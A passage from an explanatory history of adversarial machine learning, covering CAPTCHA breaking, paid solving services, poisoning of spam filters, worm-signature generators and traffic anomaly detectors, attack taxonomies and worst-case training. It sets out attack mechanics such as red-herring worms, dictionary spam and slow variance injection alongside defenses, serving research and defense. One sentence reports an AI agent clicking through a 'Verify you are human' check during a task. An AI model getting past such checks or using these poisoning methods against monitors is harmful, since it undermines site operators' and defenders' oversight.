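| Mailblocks | 88.8% | 95.9% | 7 | 66.2% |
| Register.com | 95.4% | 87.1% | 5 | 47.8% |
| Yahoo, second version | 58.4% | 95.2% | 5 | 45.7% |
| Yahoo, EZ-Gimpy | 56.2% | 90.3% | 4.8 | 34.4% |
| Ticketmaster | 16.6% | 82.3% | 6.23 | 4.9% |
| Google | 10.2% | 89.3% | 6.5 | 4.9% |

The letters in Google's CAPTCHAs often touched, which protected the test far more than their distortion did. The same network would have solved about 48 percent of Google's tests if it had separated the letters perfectly, but only 10 percent if it had recognized every letter perfectly and separated them no better than before.

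A second experiment, reported in *Computers beat Humans at Single Character Recognition* (Chellapilla, Larson and colleagues, 2005), compared the network with 44 employees of a software company at reading single distorted letters and digits. The network did as well as the employees or better under every common kind of distortion and clutter. When the outlines of the characters were heavily rippled, people did poorly, while the network still read over 96 percent correctly. Because such distortion hindered people more than the network, the researchers recommended making characters harder to separate instead of harder to read.

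This advice helped, but it wasn't enough. Bursztein, Martin and Mitchell (2011), in *Text-based CAPTCHA Strengths and Weaknesses*, built a general solver called Decaptcha and tried it on 15 tests from popular websites. They considered the target of one success in 10,000 too ambitious and counted a test as broken if their program solved at least 1 percent. By that more lenient standard, Decaptcha broke every test except Google's own and reCAPTCHA, a service that supplied tests to other websites. It solved at least half the puzzles from five sites, including the game company Blizzard's, and about a quarter of Wikipedia's.

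Some designers ran the letters together but always used the same number of letters, so a program could guess where to cut without finding gaps. Bursztein and colleagues recommended varying the number and size of the characters, which causes people little trouble. Seven of the 13 broken tests required no new algorithm, which suggests that many large sites had not kept up with published attacks.

Two years later, Google's engineers dispensed with segmentation. Goodfellow, Bulatov and colleagues (2013), in *Multi-digit Number Recognition from Street View Imagery using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, were trying to read house numbers in street photographs so that Google could place buildings on its maps. Earlier systems located the digits, separated them and then read them. Theirs was a single neural network with up to eleven hidden layers that took in the whole picture X. It estimated the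 length of the number and the digit at each position, and scored each possible answer by multiplying these probabilities:

P(answer | X) = P(length is n | X) × P(first digit | X) × … × P(nth digit | X)

The network could read a whole number without being told where one digit ended and the next began. On a public collection of photographs, it got every digit right in 96 percent of the numbers. The engineers then trained a similar network on the hardest category of reCAPTCHA text, and it transcribed 99.8 percent correctly. This is the best example for the win-win argument, since the same method had also helped Google extract close to 100 million street numbers. But the engineers had worked on street numbers first, and the CAPTCHA result was a by-product.

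Bursztein and colleagues later added a warning to their paper's web page that its attacks and design advice were obsolete, because general techniques could now break text CAPTCHAs. Other researchers looked for distortions that still affected machines more than people. *A blessing in disguise* (2019) proposed altering the pictures with the small perturbations used in adversarial examples.

### A thousand answers for a dollar

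Attackers who could not write a solver could hire people to solve CAPTCHAs, which are designed to let people through. For *Re: CAPTCHAs* (Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues, 2010), researchers at the University of California, San Diego, studied this trade as both customers and workers. To avoid solving puzzles themselves, they paid each service to solve the ones it sent them. They reported that workers' pay had fallen from as much as $10 per thousand puzzles in 2007 to about 75 cents in 2010, as recruiters turned from Eastern Europe to Bangladesh, China, India and Vietnam. Customers commonly paid $1 or $2 per thousand.

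Researchers sent puzzles from 25 popular websites and reCAPTCHA to eight CAPTCHA-solving services over about five months. The median response time was 14 seconds, and for seven of the services, 86 to 89 percent of answers were correct. One service screened out Western customers by asking them to type the name of Russia's prime minister in Cyrillic.

These prices limit what any CAPTCHA can protect. At $1 per thousand, an answer costs a tenth of a cent, so a CAPTCHA alone will not deter anyone who can make more than that from an account. Making the test harder for software doesn't raise this limit, because attackers can pay people to solve it. A test that takes people longer might raise it, but legitimate visitors would take longer too.

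Cheap labor also made software less attractive. Motoyama and colleagues considered a solver that costs $10,000 to write and succeeds 30 percent of the time. With workers at 50 cents per thousand answers, the solver would need to produce 20 million correct answers, from over 65 million attempts, to become cheaper. A site would probably notice and change its test before then. One program they tried solved 30 percent of reCAPTCHA's early 2008 puzzles and 18 percent of those from late 2009, and reCAPTCHA changed its pictures again within weeks of the program's release. The owner of one solving service called software "a big waste of time" after trying it.

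They attributed this to a reversal of roles. In most security contests, the attacker produces new variants and the defender has to recognize them, which is nearly always harder. With CAPTCHAs, the attacker has to do the recognizing, and they judged that careful defenders had largely beaten software solvers. The Decaptcha results a year later only partly fit this view. The two tests that survived were Google's and reCAPTCHA's, but many well-known sites had not been careful.

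People disagreed about whether CAPTCHAs were still worth using. Krebs on Security (2012), the website of the journalist Brian Krebs, called them ineffective against automated sign-ups and comment spam as long as people would solve them for pennies a day. The blog post *Economics of CAPTCHA* (2010) quotes the opposite view, that a CAPTCHA is a cheap way to make the attacker's business harder, so a site needs its more expensive and intrusive defenses less often. The second view seems closer to right, because a tenth of a cent per account is trivial to someone who wants ten accounts for fraud but matters to a spammer who earns very little from each of a million.

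### From puzzles to risk scores

If a correct answer proves little, a site needs other evidence about the visitor. This idea is almost as old as the CAPTCHA. AltaVista's inventors suggested that users who behaved responsibly for a trial period could get a password that let them skip further puzzles. Chellapilla and colleagues, in their work on single characters, suggested that email providers use an account's sending habits to decide how often to test its owner. By 2010 many forums were blocking an internet address after five to seven wrong answers. When Google's neural network read reCAPTCHA's text in 2013, Goodfellow and colleagues described that text as only one of the cues the service used.

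In 2014 Google introduced a version of its reCAPTCHA that relies mainly on a visitor's behavior and browser. Many visitors only tick a box, while those the software flags as suspicious get a picture puzzle. A 2018 version can run without any puzzle. It gives the website a score between 0, for a likely bot, and 1, for a likely person, and the site uses the score to let the visitor in, ask for more proof or refuse entry.

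This change gives up the advantage that Motoyama and colleagues had identified. A classifier produces the risk score, so the defender again has to recognize the attacker, and the attacker can again look for behavior that passes, much as spammers looked for good words. The defender keeps some advantages. A score can draw on an account's history, which takes time to fake, and the site does not have to tell visitors why it turned them away.

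AI agents that browse the web for their users raise a different difficulty, because a shop may well want to admit an agent that has come to buy something. AltaVista's inventors had assumed that a site would want to refuse automated visitors, partly because showing an advertisement to a program has no value. In July 2025, users of OpenAI's ChatGPT agent reported that it had clicked through a "Verify you are human" checkbox while carrying out a task for them. Some companies now let agents identify themselves with cryptographic signatures, so a site can admit the ones it trusts without treating them as people.

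Proof-of-personhood schemes try to establish that a real and distinct person is behind an account. The best known, World, scans a person's iris and issues a digital credential that the holder can present to websites. Websites can use the credential to limit how many accounts one person opens, which a CAPTCHA could never do. The credential does not show who uses the account afterward, and people who once solved CAPTCHAs for a tenth of a cent each might rent out their credentials, probably at a higher price because each person has only one.

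## Poisoning spam filters and intrusion detectors, 2006 to 2012

Poisoning corrupts a filter's training data, unlike good word attacks, which leave the filter unchanged. Theorists had studied such corruption long before anyone poisoned a working filter. In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (first version 1988, journal version 1993), Kearns and Li were thinking mainly of errors from careless teachers and faulty transmission equipment, but they let an adversary choose the errors so that they would not have to assume any convenient pattern. In their model, each training example has a probability β of coming from this adversary, who has unlimited computing power and knows the correct rule and the current state of the learning algorithm.

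They found that once the adversary's share of the training data reaches a certain limit, no algorithm can succeed, however much data it has. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* gives this limit as β = ε/(1 + ε), where ε is the error rate the learner is trying to stay below. For an error rate of 10 percent, the limit is about 9.1 percent.

A simple case shows where the formula comes from. Suppose 10 percent of a company's mail consists of newsletters, and a filter has to learn whether they are spam. Of 1,000 training messages, 909 are correctly labeled, and about 91 of those are newsletters labeled "legitimate". The adversary supplies the other 91 messages, all newsletters labeled "spam". The filter now has equal evidence for both answers, and it would have the same evidence if newsletters were spam and the adversary labeled them "legitimate". More training data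 would add equally to the evidence for each answer. If the filter chooses the wrong one, it misclassifies 10 percent of the company's mail.

Random errors do much less harm than deliberate ones. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) explains that many efficient algorithms have versions that can learn to any desired accuracy when labels are wrong at random, as long as the error rate stays below one half.

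Security researchers came to poisoning through intrusion detection. An anomaly detector learns what normal activity looks like and raises an alarm when activity differs too much from it. Early attacks evaded these detectors through mimicry, in which an intruder alters malicious activity until it resembles normal activity. In 2002, David Wagner and Paolo Soto showed how an intruder could get past a detector that monitored a program's requests to the operating system by padding the malicious requests with harmless ones. If the detector keeps learning from live activity, an intruder can instead try to change what it learns to treat as normal.

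### Worms with misleading signatures

A worm is a program that spreads from computer to computer by exploiting a flaw in their software. Network operators can block a worm once they have its signature, a pattern of bytes that occurs in the worm and rarely in other traffic. Writing signatures by hand was too slow to stop a fast worm, so James Newsome, Brad Karp and Dawn Song built Polygraph (2005) to learn them. Worm authors could already encrypt each copy differently, but a few bytes have to stay the same for the exploit to work. Polygraph's simplest method collected the byte strings that appeared in every suspicious sample and blocked any traffic that contained all of them.

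A year later the same researchers attacked their own system. Newsome, Karp and Song (2006), in *Paragraph*, assumed that every sample in the suspicious pool really was a copy of the worm, so that all the labels were correct. Their worm carried "red herrings", byte strings that it did not need. Suppose the author chooses α such strings and puts each one into each copy with probability p. A given string appears in all of the first s samples with probability pˢ, so about αpˢ of the strings end up in the signature. The next copy of the worm contains all of those with probability p raised to the power αpˢ. Otherwise it gets through, so the signature's miss rate is

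1 − p^(αpˢ)

A high p gets more red herrings into the signature, but it also makes the next copy more likely to contain them all. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best compromise, p = e^(−1/s).

With 400 red herrings and 100 samples, the best p is e^(−1/100), or about 0.99. This makes pˢ equal to 1/e, or about 0.37, so about 147 of the red herrings enter the signature. A new copy contains all 147 with probability 0.99¹⁴⁷, or about 0.23, so the signature misses 77 percent of new copies even after the system is trained on 100 correctly labeled ones. At the best p, the miss rate simplifies to 1 − e^(−α/(es)), so an attacker who expects the defender to collect twice as many samples can compensate by using twice as many red herrings.

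The red herrings fit easily into a real exploit against a web server. The exploit already needed 800 bytes of padding, which Newsome and colleagues replaced with 400 two-byte strings. The measured miss rates matched those the formula predicted.

They also tried a simpler pattern, in which every copy starts with all 400 strings and the worm drops one each time the defender publishes a new signature. Each signature then fails completely until the defender catches a copy without the dropped string. In a simulation with a million vulnerable computers and 1,000 monitored addresses, a worm infected about 1,000 computers for every sample the defender saw. An ordinary polymorphic worm, which Polygraph could identify from five samples, infected 4,990 computers. The worm that dropped red herrings one by one infected 330,000, even though the simulated defender could update every signature instantly.

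Polygraph also had a Bayesian method, which resisted red herrings because it set its threshold according to false positives on innocuous traffic. Newsome and colleagues attacked it with strings found in legitimate traffic. Suppose ten strings appear together in 5 percent of legitimate requests, and each copy of the worm carries a random three of them. Each string is then in 30 percent of worm samples and 5 percent of legitimate requests, so it counts as 6-to-1 evidence of a worm. A legitimate request with all ten strings scores 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, while the worm's three strings score only 6³, or 216. Even if the bytes needed for the exploit multiply the worm's score by 100,000, it reaches only about 22 million. Any threshold low enough to catch the worm also blocks 5 percent of legitimate traffic, and collecting more samples does not help.

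Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues (2006), in *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection*, attacked Polygraph through its labels instead. Systems for collecting suspicious traffic often used decoy computers that stored whatever anyone sent them. Each time the worm sent a real copy of itself, it also sent a fake that contained no exploit but went into the same pool. Polygraph tried to separate worms from noise by repeatedly grouping the samples that shared the most distinctive strings. The attack gave each fake long random strings in common with its companion copy, so Polygraph paired worms with fakes and extracted the random strings, which would be different in the next copy.

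Polygraph's designers had reported that it could tolerate at least 80 percent noise. Perdisci and colleagues described 50 percent as enough to defeat it if the noise was deliberate, but their experiments only partly support this. The original Polygraph was not public, so they built their own version and tested it with two sets of strings. With one fake per worm, they defeated the Bayesian signatures in at least 90 percent of runs. But they defeated all three of Polygraph's signature types at once in only 44 percent of runs with one set of strings and 20 percent with the other. With two fakes per worm, those last two figures rose to 62 and 85 percent.

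The two attacks call for different defenses. Newsome and colleagues pointed out that a defender can keep fakes out of the pool by running a vulnerable program under close observation and keeping only samples that actually take it over. This doesn't stop red herrings, because the samples that carry them are real worms. For those, they recommended observing the program in the same way to find which bytes the exploit depends on, and ignoring the rest.

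### A dictionary in the spam folder

Some attackers would rather have a system block legitimate traffic. In 2006 Simon Chung and Aloysius Mok described an attack on another signature generator, Autograph, in which a computer first behaves suspiciously and then sends traffic that looks legitimate. Autograph learns a signature from this traffic and blocks everyone else's. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, did something similar to SpamBayes, which had over 700,000 downloads. (In the taxonomy that the same Berkeley group had begun publishing in 2006, attacks on training data are "causative".)

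They assumed that an organization retrains its filter regularly on the mail it receives, and that the attacker's messages all go into training with the correct label, spam. The attacker can write anything in the body of a message but cannot choose the headers. In a dictionary attack, each message contains a huge list of words, so that words from legitimate mail become evidence of spam. Apart from a correction for words with few examples, SpamBayes scores a word w as

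score(w) = S(w) / [S(w) + H(w)]

where S(w) is the share of spam messages that contain the word and H(w) is the share of legitimate ones.

Suppose a filter has trained on 5,000 spam messages and 5,000 legitimate ones. The word "turbine" appears in 10 of the legitimate messages and in no spam, so its score is 0, which is strong evidence that a message is legitimate. The attacker then adds 101 spam messages, each containing the whole dictionary. The word now appears in 2 percent of spam and 0.2 percent of legitimate mail, so its score rises to about 0.91. A word that appears in 1,000 of the legitimate messages and no spam would rise only to 0.09. The attack works because most words are rare, so a small number of spam messages can outweigh the legitimate messages that contain them.

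In the experiments, 101 attack messages in a training set of about 10,000, or 1 percent, made SpamBayes misclassify 36 percent of legitimate mail. These messages contained the 90,000 most common words from Usenet discussion groups, which worked better than a standard English dictionary because they included slang and misspellings. Under Kearns and Li's bound, that level of poisoning only prevents a learner from guaranteeing an error rate below about 1 percent, so most of the damage came from the way SpamBayes scores words.

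The 1 percent figure understates the attack's size. Nelson and colleagues acknowledged that at 2 percent of the total, the attack messages contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail. Limiting the length of training messages would have made the filter much harder to poison this way, though an attacker could respond by sending more messages that were shorter.

A focused attack needs far fewer words. For example, a contractor who wants to stop a customer from seeing a competitor's bid could send the customer spam containing the names of the competitor, its products and its employees. The filter would learn to associate those words with spam before the bid arrives. Nelson and colleagues tested this attack on 20 legitimate messages, using 300 attack messages and a training set of 5,000. When the attacker guessed only 30 percent of the words in the target message, the attack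 changed the classification of 60 percent of the targets.

They proposed a defense called Reject On Negative Impact, which tests each message before training on it. The defense trains a small filter on 20 messages, with and without the candidate, and compares the two versions on 50 others. It repeats this five times with different samples and rejects the candidate if it does too much harm. Every dictionary attack message reduced the number of legitimate messages classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while none of the 120 ordinary spam messages reduced it by more than 4.4. A cutoff between these two numbers rejected every attack message and no ordinary spam.

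The defense did not work against focused attacks. The contractor's spam harms only one message, which has not arrived yet, so testing on old mail does not reveal the harm. Nelson and colleagues also tried adjusting the filter's thresholds to suit the poisoned scores. The filter then stopped classifying legitimate mail as spam but labeled almost all spam "unsure", which would leave users to sort it themselves.

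### Making a flood look normal

Internet providers wanted to detect denial-of-service attacks, which flood a victim with traffic. A flood can be hard to notice on any one link of a large network, where it mixes with a great deal of ordinary traffic. One popular detector looked at all the links together. Traffic on different links tends to rise and fall in common patterns, for example with the time of day. A method called principal component analysis (PCA) finds the combinations of links along which traffic varies most. On Abilene, an American research network, four such components accounted for most of the variation. The detector splits each new set of measurements y into a part that the components can reproduce and a remainder:

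y = y(normal) + y(remainder)

It raises an alarm if the squared length of the remainder exceeds a threshold.

An attacker who plans to flood a path can first send irregular amounts of junk traffic along it while the detector is collecting its training data. This increases the variation along that path, and since PCA chooses its components to capture the most variation, they shift toward the path. When the flood comes, more of it falls in the normal part and less in the remainder. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues tested this in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (2008), using Abilene's traffic data, which had 2,016 measurements a week for each of 54 links. Without poisoning, the detector missed 4 percent of floods. A week of junk traffic that raised average traffic on the affected links by 4 percent doubled the miss rate, and a 10 percent rise increased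 it to 24 percent.

The attacker in these results could see how much traffic was entering the network and added the most junk when traffic was already heavy. Adding junk at random times worked less well. Giving the detector more components did not protect it.

Slow poisoning worked even better because the detector retrained every week on the previous week's traffic, after removing anything it had flagged. A small amount of junk in the first week shifted the components slightly, so a larger amount in the second week looked less unusual. Rubinstein and colleagues called this the Boiling Frog attack, after the folk tale about a frog that does not notice its water heating up. An attacker who raised traffic by about 5 percent a week for three weeks had a 50 percent chance of evading detection. *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors* (2009) reports that the slow attack needed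 much less junk traffic but took moderately longer.

Variance is easy to manipulate because it squares each deviation, which gives extreme values a lot of weight. The numbers 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 have a variance of 2, and changing the 12 to 60 raises it to 409. Robust statistics is the study of measures that a few extreme values cannot move far. One such measure, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the numbers from their median, and it is 1 for both lists.

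In *ANTIDOTE*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) built a detector that chooses its components by median absolute deviation instead of variance. They also changed how it sets its threshold, because the original method underestimated how often large remainders occur. With moderate amounts of junk traffic, the original detector's performance was close to random guessing, while ANTIDOTE kept a much better balance between misses and false alarms. Without poisoning, it performed about as well as the original. ANTIDOTE reduces the damage from poisoning but does not eliminate it, and a median offers no protection once most of the data are bad.

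### How much poison moves an average

Most of these results came from experiments on particular systems. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, argued that security also needs proofs, since an experiment tests only the attacks someone tried. They analyzed a simple detector that averages its training examples to find a center and flags anything more than a distance r away. It accepts everything else and updates the average as it goes.

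The attacker wants the detector to accept a malicious request that lies outside this boundary. The best strategy is to keep sending examples that are just inside it, in the direction of the malicious request. Each one pulls the center that way. Let n be the number of training examples at the start, and D the distance the center has to move, measured in multiples of r. If the detector remembers everything, the first poison example moves the center by about r/n, but later ones count for less because the average includes more and more examples. The number of poison examples needed is at least

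n(eᴰ − 1)

so it grows exponentially with distance. Blaine Nelson and Anthony Joseph had found this exponential growth in 2006, which seemed encouraging. But a detector that never forgets adapts very slowly when normal traffic changes. If the detector keeps a fixed window of n examples and discards an old one for each new one, every poison example moves the center by about r/n, and the attacker needs only

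nD

If the detector starts with 1,000 examples, an attacker who has to move the center by five times r needs about 147,000 poison examples when the detector has unlimited memory, but only 5,000 when it uses a fixed window.

Real attacks required moving the center much less. Kloft and Laskov measured 20 kinds of web-server exploit against ordinary web requests and found that the center had to move by only 0.06 to 0.18 times r. At 0.18, the two formulas give 197 and 180 poison examples, so unlimited memory would have helped very little. Kloft and Laskov also tried a fixed-window detector that discarded the old example closest to the new one to preserve variety. The attacks still succeeded after replacing at most 35 percent of the training examples.

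So far the attacker has been the only one sending examples. On a working network, honest traffic keeps pulling the center back. If the attacker sends a share ν of the traffic, the pull and the push balance when the center has moved by

D = ν/(1 − ν)

On average it never gets farther, no matter how long the attack lasts. This limit is Kearns and Li's formula rearranged, with distance in place of error rate. It has the same form because the poison again has to balance the honest examples. For the 20 exploits, the attacker would have needed between about 5 and 15 percent of all traffic. In a simulation of one exploit that should have required 15.2 percent, the attack failed with 14 percent and succeeded with 16.

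The limit assumes that the detector keeps accepting honest traffic after the center has moved. If it rejects some of that traffic, the attacker's share of the accepted examples grows and the center moves faster. Kloft and Laskov therefore recommended suspending learning whenever false alarms exceed a set rate, and proved that a similar limit then holds. This protects a busy website well, because 5 percent of its traffic is hard to generate, but protects a quiet one less well.

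### Computing the worst training example

The most damaging poison is easy to work out for a simple average. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) presented a way to search for it in a more complicated classifier, the support vector machine. This classifier separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them, while allowing some examples to fall on the wrong side with a penalty. The boundary depends only on the support vectors, which are the examples on the edge of the margin, inside it, or on the wrong side of the boundary.

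The attacker wants to find the training example that does the most damage, but testing each candidate would require retraining the classifier. If the poison example moves only slightly and the same examples remain support vectors, the boundary moves smoothly, and a formula gives the change. The attacker can therefore compute the gradient of the classifier's error with respect to the poison example's position. The search starts with a copy of an ordinary example, with its label changed to the wrong one. The attacker trains the classifier with it, measures the error on separate validation data, moves the example a small step along the gradient, and repeats until the gain is negligible.

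Biggio and colleagues tried this on images of handwritten digits, training classifiers on 100 images to tell 7 from 1, 9 from 8, or 4 from 0. In the runs they presented, a single poison image raised the error rate from between 2 and 5 percent to between 15 and 20 percent, far more than the mislabeled image the search had started with did. As the search went on, the lower part of a 7 labeled "1" gradually straightened to look more like a 1.

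One image in 101 is again about 1 percent of the training data. But the training sets were very small, and the results varied widely across many runs. The researchers also assumed that the attacker knew the training data, which they called generally unrealistic, though an attacker might collect similar data as a substitute. The attacker also had to choose the poison example's label, which was a more serious practical limit. A spammer can send any message but cannot make the recipient mark it as legitimate, and Biggio and colleagues left open how to find poison that a human labeler would mislabel. Later researchers adapted gradient-based poisoning to neural networks, and some of their attacks leave every label correct.

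## General frameworks, game models and worst-case training before 2013

By 2006, researchers had defeated spam filters, worm detectors and CAPTCHAs, but they had no common terms for comparing the attacks. A group at Berkeley proposed some. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, described any attack on a learning system by three properties:

- Influence. A causative attack changes the training data. An exploratory attack leaves training alone and looks for inputs that the finished system misjudges, or probes the system for information.
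- Security violation. An integrity attack gets something harmful past the system. An availability attack causes so many errors that people can no longer use the system, often because it blocks legitimate activity.
- Specificity. A targeted attack aims at one input or a few, while an indiscriminate attack can succeed with any input from a broad class. This is a matter of degree.

Causative attacks are what most later authors call poisoning, and evasion is the main kind of exploratory attack. Four of the attacks on spam filters and traffic detectors fit the scheme like this:

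| Attack | Influence | Violation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding good words to spam | Exploratory | Integrity | Either |
| Sending junk traffic before a flood, to mislead the PCA detector | Causative | Integrity | Targeted |
| Sending spam that contains a whole dictionary, to mislead SpamBayes | Causative | Availability | Indiscriminate |
| Sending spam that contains words from a competitor's bid | Causative | Availability | Targeted |

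The scheme has eight combinations, so researchers could look for ones that nobody had tried. Huang, Joseph and colleagues recalled in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2011) that this led them to poison SpamBayes. Most known attacks by real spammers were exploratory integrity attacks, which other researchers had already studied in detail, so the group tried a causative availability attack.

*The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010), a longer version of the taxonomy, includes an example of a causative integrity attack. A spammer plans to send the pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" and first sends "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" This earlier message sounds like friendly advice but contains the same words as the pitch, so a filter that only checks which words are present cannot distinguish the two. If the filter trains on the earlier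 message as legitimate mail, the pitch will get through later.

The same survey found hardly any exploratory availability attacks on learning systems. In one hypothetical case, a spammer forges the victim's address as the sender, so that bounced messages and angry replies fill the victim's inbox, but this doesn't exploit any weakness in what the filter learned. Barreno and colleagues suspected that an attacker who wants to shut down a service but can't control its training data usually has easier ways to do it.

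Huang and colleagues added privacy as a third kind of violation, in which an attacker uses a system's answers to infer confidential information from its training data. Integrity, availability and privacy are still among the main divisions in NIST's 2025 taxonomy. Researchers mostly replaced "causative" and "exploratory" with "poisoning" and "evasion".

### The order of play and the strength of an attack

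The Berkeley group also described attack and defense as a game with a fixed order of moves:

1. The defender chooses a learning algorithm.
2. The attacker, who may know the algorithm, chooses a procedure for corrupting the training data and another for producing the inputs that the system will face later.
3. The algorithm learns a classifier from the training data.
4. The classifier judges the later inputs, and each decision has a cost or benefit for both sides.

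In an exploratory attack, the attacker uses only the procedure for choosing later inputs. That procedure can depend on the finished classifier, for example when the attacker sends it queries. The defender therefore has to choose a learning algorithm that will still do well after the attacker has responded to the classifier it produces. In the basic version of the game, every loss to the defender is an equal gain for the attacker, though Barreno and colleagues said their argument did not depend on this. The game is more useful for planning a test than for predicting what will happen, because it does not specify what the attacker can do.

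Battista Biggio, Giorgio Fumera and Fabio Roli, at the University of Cagliari in Italy, developed a testing procedure that fills in those details. The tester sets out a threat model and works out the best attack under it, then simulates that attack at increasing strength, starting from zero, and measures the classifier's performance each time. Strength can be the number of words a spammer may change or the share of the training data a poisoner controls. A plot of performance against strength is called a security evaluation curve.

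The good word experiments by Jorgensen and colleagues show why a curve is more informative than one accuracy figure. Without an attack, naive Bayes caught slightly more spam than their split filter, but it caught far less when half the spam carried 500 good words. The two curves cross in between, so the better filter depends on how many good words the owner expects spammers to add.

Each curve shows the classifier's performance against one simulated attack, so it is best read as an upper limit on the classifier's security. Researchers studying image classifiers later drew the same kind of plot, of accuracy against the perturbation budget ε.

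### Training on the worst case

The 2006 taxonomy came with some suggestions for defenses, which Barreno and colleagues called speculative. One was regularization, a standard method for keeping a learned rule simple. Instead of minimizing only the error on the training data, the algorithm minimizes

error on the training data + λ × complexity of the rule

For a linear classifier, complexity can be measured as the sum of the squared weights. A larger λ gives the training data less influence over the rule. The Berkeley group hoped that this would also leave an attacker less to exploit, although the rule would adapt less well to legitimate data.

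Other researchers built the attacker into training. In 2003, Laurent El Ghaoui and two colleagues at Berkeley assumed that each feature of a training example could lie anywhere within a known interval, and chose the classifier with the smallest error when every example took its worst possible values. In *Nightmare at Test Time*, Globerson and Roweis (2006) considered features that disappear after training, such as a word that a spammer stops using or a camera pixel that fails. They wanted a classifier that did not rely too heavily on any one feature.

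Their method starts from the loss used by support vector machines. Let y be +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail. The hinge loss is

max(0, 1 − y × score)

which is zero if the score is on the correct side by at least 1 and otherwise grows steadily. Now let an adversary delete any K features from each example. The most damaging choice is to delete the K features that contribute most to the correct answer. If S is the sum of their contributions, the worst-case loss is

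max(0, 1 − y × score + S)

In the four-word filter, "Claim your free prize" scores 5, with 3 from "prize" and 2 from "free". If K is 1, the adversary deletes "prize", which leaves a score of 2 and a loss of zero. If K is 2, it deletes both words, which leaves a score of 0 and a loss of 1.

Training then finds the weights that minimize the total worst-case loss plus a regularization penalty. The adversary's best deletions change whenever the weights change, but the largest of several convex functions is itself convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. Globerson and Roweis rewrote the problem as a quadratic program, a standard form that existing software could solve for about 1,000 examples with 1,000 features each.

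They tested the method on pairs of handwritten digits, training on 50 images of each digit. The most damaging deletions were easy to interpret. Removing the worst 50 pixels from a 9, for example, made it look much like a 7. When they deleted up to 150 of the 784 pixels from each test image, the new classifier lost less accuracy than an ordinary support vector machine. On a public collection of 4,601 emails, the new classifier did better even with no deletions, perhaps because both were trained on only 50 messages and the ordinary one fitted them too closely.

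These experiments are weaker evidence about attackers than the method's design suggests. The digit tests deleted pixels at random, as a failing camera might, but an adversary would choose which ones to delete. Globerson and Roweis also chose K using separate images with the same number of deletions as the test images, but a filter's owner does not know in advance how many words spammers will drop.

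In 2007, Choon Hui Teo, Globerson, Roweis and Alex Smola extended the idea from deletions to any set of changes that should not affect the answer, such as slightly shifting or rotating a digit. They trained their classifier on the worst permitted version of each example. Aleksander Mądry's 2017 work on neural networks used the same basic formula, minimizing the maximum loss over permitted changes.

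### Which weights are safest

For a linear classifier, the worst small change has an exact formula. Suppose the attacker can change each feature xⱼ by some amount δⱼ between −ε and ε. The score is w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b, where b is a constant, so y × score changes by

y(w₁δ₁ + … + wₙδₙ)

The attacker wants this to be as negative as possible. The term for feature j can't go below −ε|wⱼ|, and the attacker reaches that value by moving xⱼ by ε in the direction that hurts. Because the limit applies to each feature separately, the attacker can do this to all of them at once. The worst case is therefore

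y × score − ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|)

No search is necessary, and a defender can put this expression straight into the hinge loss and train on it.

The damage can be large when there are many features. If a digit image has 784 pixels and the average absolute weight is 0.05, changing every pixel by 0.1 can move the score by almost 4. In 2014, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues used the same calculation to explain why neural networks were easy to fool.

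The safest weights depend on how the attacker's budget works. Suppose a filter has three features, each equal to 1 in a typical spam message. The weights (3, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1) both give that message a score of 3. These are the lowest scores an attacker can reach under different limits:

| What the attacker can do | Weights (3, 0, 0) | Weights (1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 3 |
| Change each feature by up to 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
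| Delete one feature | 0 | 2 |
| Make changes that add up to 1.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 |

Spreading the weights helps a lot if the attacker can concentrate on one feature, but it makes no difference in this example if each feature has its own limit of 0.5, because both sets of absolute weights add up to 3. Concentrated weights can even do better under a per-feature limit. If the second and third features were only 0.5 in typical spam, the weights (2, 1, 1) would also give a score of 3, but the attacker could lower it by 2, compared with 1.5 for the concentrated weights. A defense tuned to one kind of limit may therefore be a poor choice against another.

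The general rule uses the dual norm, which is the most that a change of size 1 can move the score. If size means the largest change to any feature, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights. If size means the sum of the absolute changes, the dual norm is the largest absolute weight. If size means straight-line distance, the dual norm is the length of the weight vector, the square root of the sum of the squared weights.

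Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, used this to connect worst-case training with regularization. Their adversary has a total budget c to divide among all the training examples. They proved that, if no linear rule can separate the two classes perfectly, minimizing the worst-case loss is the same as minimizing

ordinary hinge loss + c × dual norm of the weights

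The added term is a regularization penalty. When distance is measured in a straight line, the term penalizes the length of the weight vector, as an ordinary support vector machine does.

The proof relies on the fact that changing an example by an amount d can raise its hinge loss by at most d times the dual norm. A total budget of c can therefore raise the total loss by at most c times the dual norm. The adversary can always reach this limit by using the whole budget on one example that the classifier already gets wrong, because that example's loss is already above zero and all of the change adds to it. The assumption that the classes cannot be perfectly separated guarantees that such an example exists.

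This gave an exact meaning to the Berkeley group's suggestion that regularization might be a defense, but only a limited one, because the limit on a spammer's changes normally applies to each message separately. If a training set contains 5,000 spam messages and the spammer can change every one by 0.1, the total change is 500. Setting c to 500 would cover this spammer, but it would also guard against someone who made the entire change of 500 to a single message, which might distort the filter unnecessarily. Xu and colleagues regarded separate limits as too pessimistic because they allow every example to take its worst value at once. That objection is fair for random disturbances, but a spammer with a good template can alter every message in the most damaging way. Xu and colleagues mainly wanted to explain why support vector machines work well on new data, and spam was only one of their examples.

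### Games in which both sides have costs

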